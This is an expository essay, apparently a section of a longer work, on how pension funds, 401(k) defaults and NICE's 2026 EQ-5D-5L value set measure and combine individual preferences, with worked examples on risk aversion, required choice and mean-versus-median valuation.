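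The 13.23% is also less certain than it looks. The loss from the plans' caution would be smaller if the premium were lower or risk aversion were higher. The plans' actual portfolios would suit members with a γ above 4.5, and at that level the losses in the earlier table are less than half of those at a γ of 2. The model also leaves out loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, and assumes that members keep the same portfolio from their first job until death. Alserda and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and it would be rash for a fund to move everything into shares because of it. But it shows that trustees can lose their members more money by misjudging average risk aversion than by ignoring the differences between members.

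### Who answers the surveys

Kortleve works at PGGM, a company that runs pensions for several funds and has surveyed their members. Members chose a risk level from 0 to 10 in an online tool, which immediately showed how each level changed their expected pension and the range of possible outcomes.

Only about 10% of those invited completed the survey. Older, better-educated and better-paid members were more likely to take part, and those with debts were less likely. PGGM adjusted its analysis for this and often ran an extra round of recruitment to reach younger members. Such adjustments work if the low earners who answered want the same things as the low earners who didn't. They can't correct the results if people who enjoy thinking about investments are both keener on risk and more likely to respond.

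About 20% of those who finished failed a control question. They had chosen a high level of risk in the tool but later said they wanted no risk. PGGM excluded them, which left usable answers from about 8% of the members invited.

Excluding contradictory answers can also bias the result. Suppose 100 people finish the survey, the fund excludes 20 based on the control question, and 40 of the remaining 80 want a high-risk portfolio. The fund would report that half its members want high risk. The true share would be 40% if the 20 misunderstood the tool and wanted no risk, or 60% if they misread the control question and wanted high risk. AFM advises funds to compare the results with and without the excluded people, and to check whether some groups are more likely to fail the control question.

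De Zwart, Goossens and colleagues (2025) also give a figure of about 20% in *Een verkenning van het geïntegreerd meten van duurzaamheids- en risicopreferenties*, a report for the Dutch pension research network Netspar. The figure comes from their own experience and Kortleve is a co-author, so the two sources aren't independent.

### Different questions, different coefficients

A more serious problem is that the coefficient depends on the question. In *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2023) gave members of the Dutch construction industry's pension fund three well-known tests in one survey. They invited about 25,000 people, and 1,601 (6.4%) answered every question.

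The first test was a sequence of coin tosses like the one described earlier, but with five questions. In the second, members chose one of four coin tosses. In the third, they chose how to divide €10,000 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. This involved no chance, but under the standard utility formula the same γ determines how evenly people want to spread money over time.

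The median γ was 5.6 on the first test, 3.0 on the second and 0.3 on the third. The next table shows what these medians would mean for a 25-year-old who earns $50,000, using the best portfolios that Alserda and colleagues calculated for the nearest γ in their tables:

| Test | Median γ | Best equity share, official premium | 2 points lower | 4 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of coin tosses | 5.6 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
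| One of four coin tosses | 3.0 | 100% | 82% | 54% |
| Earlier or later payment | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the official premium, a fund would hold mostly or only shares whichever test it used. With a premium 4 points lower, the portfolio for the same people would range from 38% to 100% in shares, depending on the test.

Which members appeared most cautious also depended on the test. Results from the two coin-toss tests had a correlation of about 0.5, but results from the third test had almost no correlation with either (0.07 and 0.06). The third test may measure something else, since a person can dislike gambling and still be happy to wait for a larger payment. The differences between the two coin-toss results may come partly from the tests' scales, because the second test had only four possible results and couldn't record a γ above 5.5.

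Careless answers can look like strong preferences. On the first test, nearly 30% of manual workers had a γ above 20, compared with 10% of office workers. Someone with a γ of 20 would refuse a coin toss that would either double their pension or cut it by 4%. Few people are that cautious, but anyone who picks the safer option five times in a row gets an extreme score. Manual workers were also more likely to give the same answer to all five questions and felt less certain about their choices. A fund that took the scores literally might invest too cautiously for manual workers because they found the survey confusing.

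Goossens and colleagues also tried turning the survey into a game, in which members steered a boat towards the island that represented the pension they preferred. The game hardly changed the median results, and only 5.5% of those invited finished it, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary questionnaire.

The context in which a question is asked matters more than its graphics. Goossens and de Vries gave a representative panel of Dutch adults the same kind of coin toss, described to some as a choice between pensions and to others as a lottery. The mean γ was 4.80 for pensions and 3.39 for lotteries. This difference supports the regulator's insistence on realistic pension amounts. The higher pension figure also casts more doubt on the 13.23%, because it is far above the mean of 1.93 in the five company plans and close to the level at which those plans' portfolios would make sense.

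According to de Zwart and colleagues, researchers haven't agreed on a best method, and no existing method predicts well how people behave when they face real risks. Small design details can matter too. If the slider in an online tool starts at a risk-free portfolio, people tend to stay near it and appear more cautious. De Zwart and colleagues recommend combining several methods and repeating the survey at different times.

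Averaging reduces random error, and it helped in the five company plans, where personal characteristics explained three times as much of the combined measure as of the lottery answers alone. But an average of 5.6, 3.0 and 0.3 isn't necessarily closer to the truth than any one of them. If some methods are biased, the average depends on which ones the fund includes. Reporting the results separately would at least let trustees see how much the results differ.

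### When risk looks free

AFM's *Haal waardevolle inzichten uit het RPO* (2024), a review of surveys that funds had carried out, found clear improvements on the year before. Nearly all the surveys now covered a wide enough range of preferences, and all of them showed net pensions including the state pension. But some had so many questions about members' finances that many people gave up, and funds often didn't record clearly how they had dealt with contradictory answers.

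Some surveys also asked questions that couldn't reveal anyone's preferences. The riskier option offered a higher expected pension with little or no extra risk, so members had no reason to refuse it. This happened mainly with long investment periods, because in models that assume high share returns, shares can eventually match the safe option even in a bad outcome. One fund dealt with this by capping the annual return on shares in the scenarios it showed its youngest members.

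The cap makes the question more informative but the forecast less realistic. Under the law, members should see a realistic picture of their pensions, but AFM considers it more important to isolate their attitude to risk, and suggests telling them that the amounts are only examples. This approach seems right for measuring γ. However, if the fund believes the uncapped forecast, it should use that forecast to choose the portfolio, and young members' preferences will then make little difference. The same effect made the value of individualising so small in the five company plans.

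### What trustees should do with the answers

Since both risk aversion (γ) and the equity premium are uncertain, a fund's trustees could start by calculating the best portfolio for several plausible values of each. They can act without settling which survey method is right if the best portfolio hardly changes across those values, but they should be wary of relying on a single survey's average if it changes a lot.

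Trustees also need a rule for combining members' preferences. A majority vote may favour a different portfolio from the one that minimises members' total loss. Measuring that loss in money gives high earners more influence because they have more at stake, which Alserda and colleagues note may be socially undesirable. A fund could instead average the portfolios that are best for each member, weighting members equally or by the pension they have built up. Each of these rules favours some income or age groups over others, and a survey of risk preferences cannot determine which rule is fair.

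Kortleve's results suggest that the choice may often matter less than it seems, because many members were comfortable with a wide range of risk. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 10, one member prefers 5 but accepts anything from 2 to 8, another accepts 4 to 6, and a third accepts 6 to 9. Their first choices may be far apart, but all three accept a 6. A fund could look for the level that the most members accept, and pay particular attention to members with narrow ranges.

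Wide ranges also make economic sense. In the simulation for a 25-year-old earning $50,000, a member with a γ of 6 did best with 78% in shares, but any allocation from 60% to 100% was less than $370 a year worse. Some members may instead give a wide range because they don't understand the question well enough to have a firm view. Ranges were narrower in funds whose members were better educated and better paid, which fits either explanation. AFM therefore expects funds to decide in advance how they will use such answers and to test whether the question measures what they intend.

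### Whether age groups are the right unit

Age is a good guide to how much risk members can bear. A young worker has decades of future earnings, which don't usually rise and fall with the stock market, so a loss on their pension savings affects a smaller part of their lifetime income. Someone about to retire has little time to make up a loss.

Age is a weak guide to how much risk members want to bear. Younger members are more willing to take risks on average, but age and other characteristics together explained only 5.6% of the variation in risk preferences in the five company plans. Two colleagues aged 42 may therefore differ almost as much as any two members of the fund, and dividing members into narrower age groups wouldn't help.

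Income may deserve more attention. Alserda and colleagues estimated that individual portfolios would add nothing for people earning $20,000 and 0.81% for those earning $60,000. The gain varied less with age, from 0.27% for members 42 years from retirement to 0.65% for those 21 years from it. Funds already know what their current members earn, and the AFM accepts that groups may differ in more than age, for example in type of work. A fund that can survey only some of its members in depth would learn the most from better-paid people in mid-career.

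Even a group defined by both age and income would contain cautious and bold members. Helping both requires letting them hold different portfolios, which the law allows under one of its two main types of contract. In the solidarity contract, the fund sets one investment policy, which varies by age group and sometimes by whether a member is still working. In the flexible contract, the fund can offer several levels of risk, with a default for members who don't choose. Few providers planned to offer these options as of November 2025, according to de Zwart and colleagues.

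So a fund needs a single policy for all its members only because of the contract that employers and unions choose. A common portfolio lets generations share risks that would be hard for one person to bear alone, which may well be worth more than 0.53% of a pension. If the gain from individual portfolios is closer to 2%, the case for a single policy is weaker. Employers and unions should compare this gain with the value of sharing risk before they choose a contract.

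## Retirement savings defaults and required choices

A Dutch pension fund may have to give its members one portfolio, but colleagues don't have to save the same share of their pay. In a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, each employee can choose a contribution rate and change it later. The employer still has to decide what happens to people who do nothing, and Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, compare three ways of doing so:

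- Standard enrolment: employees save nothing unless they sign up.
- Automatic enrolment: employees save at a rate the employer has picked unless they change it or leave the plan.
- Active decision: there is no default, and each new employee must state a choice by a deadline.

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Everyone remains free to choose, yet automatic enrolment can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points, and about three quarters of participants at first keep both the contribution rate and the investments that the employer picked. An active decision instead requires each employee to make a choice, which is a simple way of asking people individually what they want. It takes everyone's time, including that of people who would have been happy with the default.

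### When to set a default and when to make people choose

In the model that Carroll and colleagues use to compare these policies, each worker has an ideal savings rate that the employer can't observe. Changing the rate takes more effort in some months than in others because some months are busier. A worker who changes the rate makes that effort once and stays at the ideal rate. A worker who waits suffers a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the default and ideal rates, then faces the same decision next month.

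Waiting can be sensible, since next month may be quieter. But workers also procrastinate, which the model represents by multiplying all future costs by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, an hour's effort next month feels like 24 minutes now. A worker changes the rate this month only if:

effort now < β × (loss from waiting a month + expected total cost from then on)

The employer wants workers to do well by their own long-run standards, and so counts future costs in full.

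Suppose the change takes between 15 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes, with an average of an hour, and that spending a month 10 percentage points from the ideal rate is as bad as an hour's effort. A month at 5 points away is then as bad as 15 minutes' effort. Solving the model gives each worker's expected total cost in hours:

| Distance from default to ideal rate | No procrastination (β = 1) | Strong procrastination (β = 0.4) |
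|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 2 points | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 5 points | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 10 points | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 15 points | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 20 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A required choice takes an average of one hour, because people must act at once even when they are busy. Workers who don't procrastinate do at least as well under a default, because they wait only when waiting leaves them better off. A procrastinator 10 points from the default acts only if the change would take less than about 62 minutes, which happens roughly every other month, and each month of delay is as bad for them as losing another hour. At 20 points, the loss from waiting is large enough that even procrastinators act immediately. A default therefore hurts people most when it is wrong for them but not wrong enough to make them act promptly.

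The next table gives the average cost for two workforces of strong procrastinators, with ideal rates spread evenly over a narrow or a wide range:

| Ideal rates | Default in the middle | Default of 0% | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 0% to 20% | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

A 6% default is best for the workers whose ideal savings rates are similar, and a required choice is best for those whose ideal rates vary widely. The two policies do equally well when ideal rates span about 13 percentage points. Without procrastination, the workforce with varied ideal rates would lose only 0.78 hours under a 10% default, so wide differences alone don't justify making people choose.

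Carroll and colleagues prove that a default in the middle of workers' ideal savings rates is best when those rates are similar and workers procrastinate little. With more procrastination, a required choice is best if those rates differ enough, and with severe procrastination it is best no matter how similar they are. An employer could get the same result as a required choice by setting a default that nobody wants, such as saving half of one's pay, because everyone would then opt out immediately.

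If workers' preferred savings rates differ widely but workers procrastinate only mildly, the best default is somewhat above or below the middle of the range. A low default lets people who want to save little wait for a quiet month to change their rate, while prompting those who want to save a lot to change theirs at once. With a β of 0.75, the best default for the mixed workforce is about 6% (or, by symmetry, 14%), though it saves less than a minute per worker compared with a 10% default. This is an exception to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's rule of thumb that a good default minimises the number of people who opt out.

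The model assumes that workers know their ideal savings rate better than their employer does. That is plausible for how much to save, which depends on children, debts and a partner's income, but less so for how to invest, where ordinary households tend to choose worse than professional planners. An employer can ask workers to choose a savings rate and still use a default for the investments.

### A firm that required an answer

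Carroll and colleagues tested required choice using records from a large American financial services firm that had adopted it by accident. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k). Only 5% failed to return it. The firm treated them as having declined but did not publicise this. It then replaced the form with a phone line that employees could call if they wanted to join.

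The study compared 2,231 people hired from January to July 1997, who were required to choose whether to enrol, with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998 under standard enrolment. After three months, 69% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 41% of the second. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. At nine months, average contributions, counting non-participants as zero, were 4.8% of income in the first group and 3.6% in the second.

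The firm did not assign people at random, and it changed other features of the plan at the same time. For example, it introduced loans and more investment funds, which probably made joining more attractive in 1998 and would lead the study to understate the effect. The study could also overstate the effect, because employees who declined in 1997 expected to wait until January for another chance, which may have hurried some into joining. But that should have stopped mattering within a year, and the 1998 group took thirty months to reach 69%.

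The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly. Contribution rates, adjusted for age, sex, pay and marital status, varied less among those who had to choose than among the 1998 group thirty months after joining the firm. But less variation could also mean that people relied less on what they knew about their own circumstances.

Reminding employees about retirement saving is not a substitute for requiring them to choose whether to enroll. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't enrolled. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer.

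The results suggest that about 28 in every 100 new employees stayed out under standard enrolment but would have joined if asked. It is less clear why 31% did not join under required choice. The firm added at least 50 cents to each dollar employees saved, up to 5% of their pay, so refusing was expensive. Some may have needed the cash more, and others may have made a mistake.

### What inertia reveals about preferences

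An employee who stays at a default contribution rate of 3% may want to save 3%, may think a change isn't worth the trouble, or may never have thought about it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) starts with people who would choose the same option under either default. Suppose 40% of employees join a plan when they have to sign up and 90% join when they are enrolled automatically. If nobody picks an option just because it isn't the default, 40% always join, 10% never do and 50% follow the default. Four fifths of the employees whose choice doesn't depend on the default prefer to join, but the share may be different among those who follow the default.

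Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, worked out the best default under several explanations of why people stick with defaults, including the effort of opting out, procrastination and inattention. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, report that the best default was much the same under all these explanations for the firms studied. But they show that the explanation matters a great deal once the employer can also require a choice.

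If a worker would gain $1,000 by changing the savings rate but doesn't, the worker behaves as if the change cost at least $1,000. Part of this as-if cost may be real, such as time and mental effort. The rest comes from mistakes, such as overlooking the form, and a worker who had to choose would not bear that part.

Goldin and Reck studied a firm that matched half of what employees saved, up to 6% of pay. They estimated an average as-if cost of $2,028 for someone earning $40,000. A 6% default is best if more than 8% of this cost, or $162, is real, and a required choice is best if less is. At that worker's wage of about $19 an hour, $162 is more than eight hours' pay. Goldin and Reck doubt that choosing a rate takes that long, which favours a required choice.

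The required choice is also the riskier policy. Compared with everyone getting their ideal rate without effort, the 6% default costs between 0.4% and 0.5% of annual pay, whatever share of the as-if cost is real. A required choice costs nothing if none of the as-if cost is real and 4.4% of pay if all of it is. If every share is equally likely, the average loss is 0.4% for the default and 2.3% for the required choice, so an employer with no idea of the share should use the 6% default.

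Procrastination alone is unlikely to bring the real share below 8%. In a simple version of the procrastination model, that share equals β, and a β below 0.08 would mean that people barely care about next month. The share is lower if workers also wrongly expect to act soon, and zero if they never notice the decision. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) tested the explanations by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, largely because of procrastination and the mental effort of comparing savings plans. Since that effort is a real burden, the share is probably above zero.

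People who are required to choose may also choose badly. In Goldin and Reck's calculation, a required choice can't be the best policy if active choosers undersave by more than about 0.6% of their pay, even when none of the as-if cost is real.

### Smaller effects over a career

Later research finds that defaults matter less in the long run. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment had raised saving at 12 months, but much of the gain had faded by 36 months. Workers who start without automatic enrolment can make up for it by saving more later, so they lose little by waiting. Taking this into account, Choukhmane estimates that a switching cost of only about $250 explains their inertia.

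An hour or two of a $19-an-hour worker's time is worth 8% to 15% of $250, but only 1% to 2% of $2,028. The 8% threshold comes from Goldin and Reck's model and doesn't apply exactly here. Still, the $250 estimate makes inertia look more reasonable and weakens the case for requiring everyone to choose.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from employees' first year, and assuming that most would accept the increases, would have suggested that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income on average. The full estimate was 0.6%, for several reasons:

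- Employees who weren't enrolled automatically caught up over time.
- In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase.
- Many people left before they had worked long enough to keep all of the employer's contributions.
- On leaving a firm, people withdrew 42% of their balances in cash.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way at the next firm. In a review of this research, Reuter adds that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

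Small average effects can hide larger ones for some groups. In a 2019 draft, Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment had a negligible effect on lifetime wealth except among the lowest lifetime earners. The published version finds that it makes savings more equal, and that it improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution.

In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol eligible employees automatically and raise their savings rate over time unless they opt out. The requirement applies to plan years from 1 January 2025. An employer with such a plan can presumably still ask each recruit for a decision, but must enrol those who don't answer.

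A uniform default does less harm to people it doesn't suit if they can leave easily. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that when Germany introduced automatic enrolment in its public pension for low-income employees, participation rose by 23 percentage points, but most people opted out. They conclude that defaults have less effect when opting out is easy, the options are simple and there is little to gain from enrolling.

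### Defaults based on personal data

An employer can also set different defaults for different people without asking them anything. Many plans already do this for investments, with target retirement funds that hold fewer shares as the worker gets older. A default savings rate could similarly depend on age, pay or family circumstances.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared such personalised defaults with uniform defaults and active choice, weighing the effort of deciding against the harm from errors. A uniform default suits similar people facing a complicated or unfamiliar decision. Active choice suits people who differ, particularly if they can learn from choosing or have reason to distrust whoever sets the default. Personalised defaults offer most of the benefits of active choice without the effort, if the institution has good data and is trustworthy, but they also raise objections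 about privacy and autonomy.

In the model, an employer that could sort the mixed workforce, with ideal rates from 0% to 20%, perfectly into a lower and an upper half could give them defaults of 5% and 15%. This would reduce the average loss from 1.18 hours to 0.92, which is better than a required choice. Using four groups would reduce it to 0.74. But if the sorting is imperfect, wide differences remain within each group. To bring the range within each group down to the break-even of 13 points, the employer's data would have to explain about 60% of the variation in ideal rates. In the five Dutch company plans, personal characteristics explained only 5.6% of the variation in risk preferences. Savings rates may be easier to predict, since they depend more on age and income, but explaining 60% of their variation would still be difficult.

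Employees' past contribution rates partly reflect the defaults they faced, so rates that people chose under an active decision would be better data for training a model. Predicting who will respond to a message is a separate task. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing*, a study of retirement savings messages, found that messages with similar average effects could affect individuals quite differently, depending on their age, income and previous saving. Knowing which message would persuade someone to save more doesn't show whether saving more would make that person better off.

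People can't be relied on to change a default that doesn't suit them. Netspar's *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions* reports a Dutch online experiment in which people for whom a default might be unsuitable accepted it about as often as everyone else, even though changing it took little effort. A 3% default can also lower the saving of someone who would otherwise have chosen 7%. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) finds that defaults raise or lower average savings depending on what people would have chosen without them.

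Carroll and colleagues say personalised savings rates are rare partly because employers also worry about the legal consequences of treating employees differently. Regulators are nevertheless considering defaults for groups. In *People's lives are different* (2026), Patrick Coyne of the UK's Pensions Regulator asks whether grouping savers could help those with career breaks get a sustainable income in retirement.

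Carroll and colleagues expect that combining defaults with active decisions will be most useful. For example, an employer could require an answer within 30 days and enrol anyone who misses the deadline at a rate based on age and pay. A poorly chosen rate would then affect only the people who didn't reply. At the firm that used the paper form, 5% of new employees didn't reply.

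## One set of health values for the British health service

An employer can let each worker save a different share of their pay, but the National Health Service (NHS) buys everyone's medicines from one budget. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new medicines are worth their price. It may have to compare a drug that relieves migraine with one that gives cancer patients a few more months of life, so it needs to know how bad it is to live with each condition. People disagree about that, but NICE uses a single table of values for everyone.

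### How answers become a table of values

NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), with full health valued at 1 and death at 0. It prefers to describe quality of life with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which patients report on five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers for each area, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 243 health states. The newer EQ-5D-5L offers five answers for each area and can describe 3,125.

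Patients report which health state they are in, but members of the public decide how bad that state is. Researchers usually collect the public's answers with the time trade-off, the method that Sommers and colleagues used with prostate cancer patients. Someone who considers six years in full health as good as ten years in a state gives that state a value of 0.6. Researchers turn the answers into a value set, a table that gives every state a value.

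Some health states seem worse than death. To value one, an interviewer asks about ten years in full health followed by ten years in that state. If someone finds this only as good as seven years in full health, they would give up three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the state has a value of (7 − 10)/10, or −0.3. The lowest possible value is −1.

Interviewers could not ask about all 3,125 states. The newest British value set, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Bray, 2026), is based on 1,200 interviews that covered 102 states. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each level of each problem takes off the value of full health. If moderate mobility problems took off 0.12 and slight pain 0.06, for example, a person with both would have a value of 0.82, even if no interviewer had asked about that combination.

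The answers depend on people's attitudes to the future and to loss, as well as on how bad they think a state is. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, lists several known biases in the time trade-off. Someone who cares little about the distant future will readily give up the last of the ten years, which makes the state look worse than they think it is, while someone who hates to give up anything will trade too few years, which makes it look better.

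### How one value can decide whether the NHS pays

NICE divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold. NICE has raised this threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

Suppose a medicine costs £14,000 a year more than the existing treatment and relieves patients' extreme pain, raising their quality of life to 0.80. If the value set rates life with extreme pain at 0.24, each patient gains 0.56 QALYs a year, at a cost of £25,000 per QALY. If the rating is 0.43, the gain is 0.37 QALYs a year and the cost is about £37,800 per QALY. The medicine has the same effect on patients in both cases, but it is good value in the first and too expensive in the second.

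The opposite happens to a medicine that costs the same but gives patients an extra year of life without relieving their pain:

| Medicine costing an extra £14,000 | Cost per QALY if extreme pain has a value of 0.24 | Cost per QALY if it has a value of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Relieves the pain for a year | £25,000 | £37,800 |
| Adds a year of life in pain | £58,300 | £32,600 |

A higher value for poor health makes an extra year in that state worth more, but leaves less to gain from curing it.

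### The new values of 2026

NICE long used values from a 1993 survey of about 3,000 people. A replacement set of values for England was published in 2018, but NICE rejected it after independent reviewers questioned the data and modelling. Brouwer advised NICE to commission a new study, but pointed out that the rejected values weren't necessarily wrong. No one can check a value set against people's true preferences, because only their answers can be observed.

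On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the values by Rowen and colleagues (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026). Under the plan in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), these values apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE won't reopen earlier recommendations just to use them.

The worst state has almost the same value in both sets, −0.594 in the old one and −0.567 in the new. But the average over all states is much higher in the new set, 0.32 compared with 0.14 in the old. The old set subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem in at least one area, which affected 87% of its states.

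Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, estimated what the change would do. They took the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions from 2016 to 2024 and replaced only the quality-of-life values. To convert them, they used data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire. The median changes were:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
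|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer decisions became more favourable, and all 11 decisions in the last row became less favourable. In the middle row, seven became more favourable and four less favourable. If it followed the median change, a medicine in the last row that cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost about £39,700, which is above NICE's range. A cancer medicine that cost £39,000 per QALY would fall to about £34,300, just inside the range.

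The medicines that lost out were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, eczema and psoriasis. These types of medicine make up about a fifth of NICE's recent appraisals, while cancer medicines make up more than half. NICE also listed people with multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy among those who might lose out.

The 59% rise comes from only 11 decisions, and most of those medicines brought very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of it. NICE expects little effect on patients' access, partly because of confidential prices that outsiders can't check. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, for which Lamb writes, tested 71 appraisals and found a similar pattern, but warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members sell those medicines, so they benefit from a generous valuation. *15,000 patients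 per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the higher threshold helps both kinds of medicine and that the association estimates it could benefit 15,000 patients a year.

It is unclear how much the public's preferences have changed. People are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, according to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, but part of the difference comes from the new questionnaire and better methods of asking and modelling. Of the five areas of health, anxiety or depression and usual activities now weigh more, and mobility and self-care less, while pain remains the greatest concern, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. Some treatments for mental illness may therefore gain from the change even if they don't extend life.

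### Why averaging is a political choice

The two values for extreme pain in the earlier example come from the same answers. In the 1993 survey, 735 people valued a state with extreme pain or discomfort but no other problems, and the mean of their answers was 0.24 and the median 0.43. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, argues that choosing between such figures is a political decision, which researchers have mostly made without discussion by taking the mean.

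The mean was lower than the median because some people considered the state far worse than death. As a result, 58% of the 735 wanted a value above the mean. Schneider objects that using the mean gives people with extreme views more influence, which conflicts with the principle of one person, one vote.

Defenders of the mean usually say that it leads to the largest total benefit. Schneider replies that it would if NICE counted each patient's gain by that patient's own values. But NICE counts every gain by society's value, so adding up QALYs doesn't add up anyone's utilities. People give different values for extreme pain because they disagree, and there is no true value for them to be wrong about, so the mean can't be a way of cancelling out errors either.

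The first of these arguments seems too strong. If patients in extreme pain have roughly the same mix of preferences as the public, the public's mean is a good estimate of the patients' average. Multiplying it by the number of patients then gives about the right total, even though the mean is wrong for nearly every individual. The median doesn't have this property. But patients may differ systematically from the public, and a larger total is only one possible goal.

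The mean also depends on the lowest answer the survey allows. Suppose a tenth of respondents answer −1, the minimum, but would answer −2 if they could. Allowing that answer would lower the mean by 0.1 and wouldn't change the median.

The most common answer, or mode, is clearly worse than either. For extreme pain, the mode was 1, given by 72 people who would not give up any of their life to avoid the pain. Ninety percent of the respondents wanted a lower value.

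For one state considered alone, the median is the natural democratic choice. Only 49.5% of respondents wanted a value above 0.43 and only 48.3% wanted one below it, so neither side had a majority for moving it. The trouble starts when NICE compares two states, as it must to measure the benefit of any treatment. Schneider gives an example with three people and two states:

| | State A | State B | Better state |
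|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.65 | 0.44 | A |
| Second person | 0.94 | 0.83 | A |
| Third person | 0.34 | 0.98 | B |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.83 | B |

Two of the three people prefer A, but B has the higher median value. The median for A is the first person's value and the median for B is the second person's, so the difference of 0.18 between them doesn't describe anybody's preference. A treatment that moved patients from A to B would appear to gain 0.18 QALYs a year, although most of the group thinks it would make them worse off.

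B also has the higher mean, 0.75 to 0.64, but this result is easier to defend because the third person prefers B by 0.64, while the other two prefer A by only 0.21 and 0.11. The difference between two means always equals the average of people's own differences, so the mean at least measures consistently how much people think a treatment helps, which is a considerable advantage in a system meant to measure improvements.

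### Voting on each medicine

Schneider suggests another way to respect the majority, by counting votes on medicines instead of averaging values for health states. Researchers would use each person's own values to calculate how many QALYs a medicine brings to patients. If the cost per QALY were below the threshold, that person would count as voting for the medicine, and the NHS would fund it if a majority voted for it. Nobody would have to study the medicine or cast an actual vote.

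A vote would give everyone equal weight and show the public how many people's values supported each decision, but it would ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose a medicine costs £12,000 a year and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY, so the medicine must bring at least 0.40 QALYs. It brings 0.38 by the values of 60 people out of 100, and 0.90, more than twice the minimum, by the values of the other 40. The NHS would reject it by 60 votes to 40, even though the average gain is 0.588 QALYs, which makes the cost per QALY about £20,400.

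Voting also becomes unreliable when the NHS has to choose among several medicines at once, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings can entirely avoid this problem. Each voter might also need a different threshold, because the threshold is meant to reflect the health that the NHS could produce by spending the money elsewhere, and the size of that gain depends on whose values one uses.

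Schneider doesn't expect NICE to adopt this system soon. Another option, which Schneider takes from work by Dewitt and colleagues, is to ask people how they want their answers combined. Researchers would identify the relevant ethical principles, build a value set from each and let participants compare the sets over several rounds. People may well disagree about this too, but they would at least make the choice themselves.

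### A value set for one person

A vote on medicines requires every voter's values for thousands of states, and time trade-off interviews provide only a few answers from each person. Researchers normally need around 1,000 respondents to estimate one value set. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, tested an online tool that builds a complete one, called a personal utility function, from a single person's answers. The main steps are:

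1. People mark how much health someone with slight, moderate or severe problems has left, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They decide which of the five extreme problems is worst, give 100 points to escaping it and score the other four against it.
3. They say whether the worst possible state, with extreme problems in every area, is better or worse than death. If it is worse, a series of comparisons finds a milder state that is about as bad as death. If it is better, they mark its position on a scale from death to full health.

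Suppose someone gives 100 points to escaping extreme pain, 80 to mobility, 70 to anxiety or depression, and 50 each to self-care and usual activities, a total of 350. The person considers the combination of extreme pain, immobility and extreme depression as bad as death. These three add up to 250 points, and death is 1 unit below full health, so 250 points equal 1 unit. Extreme pain alone lowers the value of full health by 100/250, or 0.40, to 0.60. The worst state has a value of 1 − 350/250, or −0.40.

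A second person gives the same points but would much rather live in the worst state than die, and gives that state a value of 0.5. For this person 350 points equal only half a unit, so extreme pain lowers the value by 0.14, to 0.86. The two people agree about how the five problems compare, but relieving extreme pain brings nearly three times as many QALYs by the first person's values, only because they differ about how the worst state compares with death.

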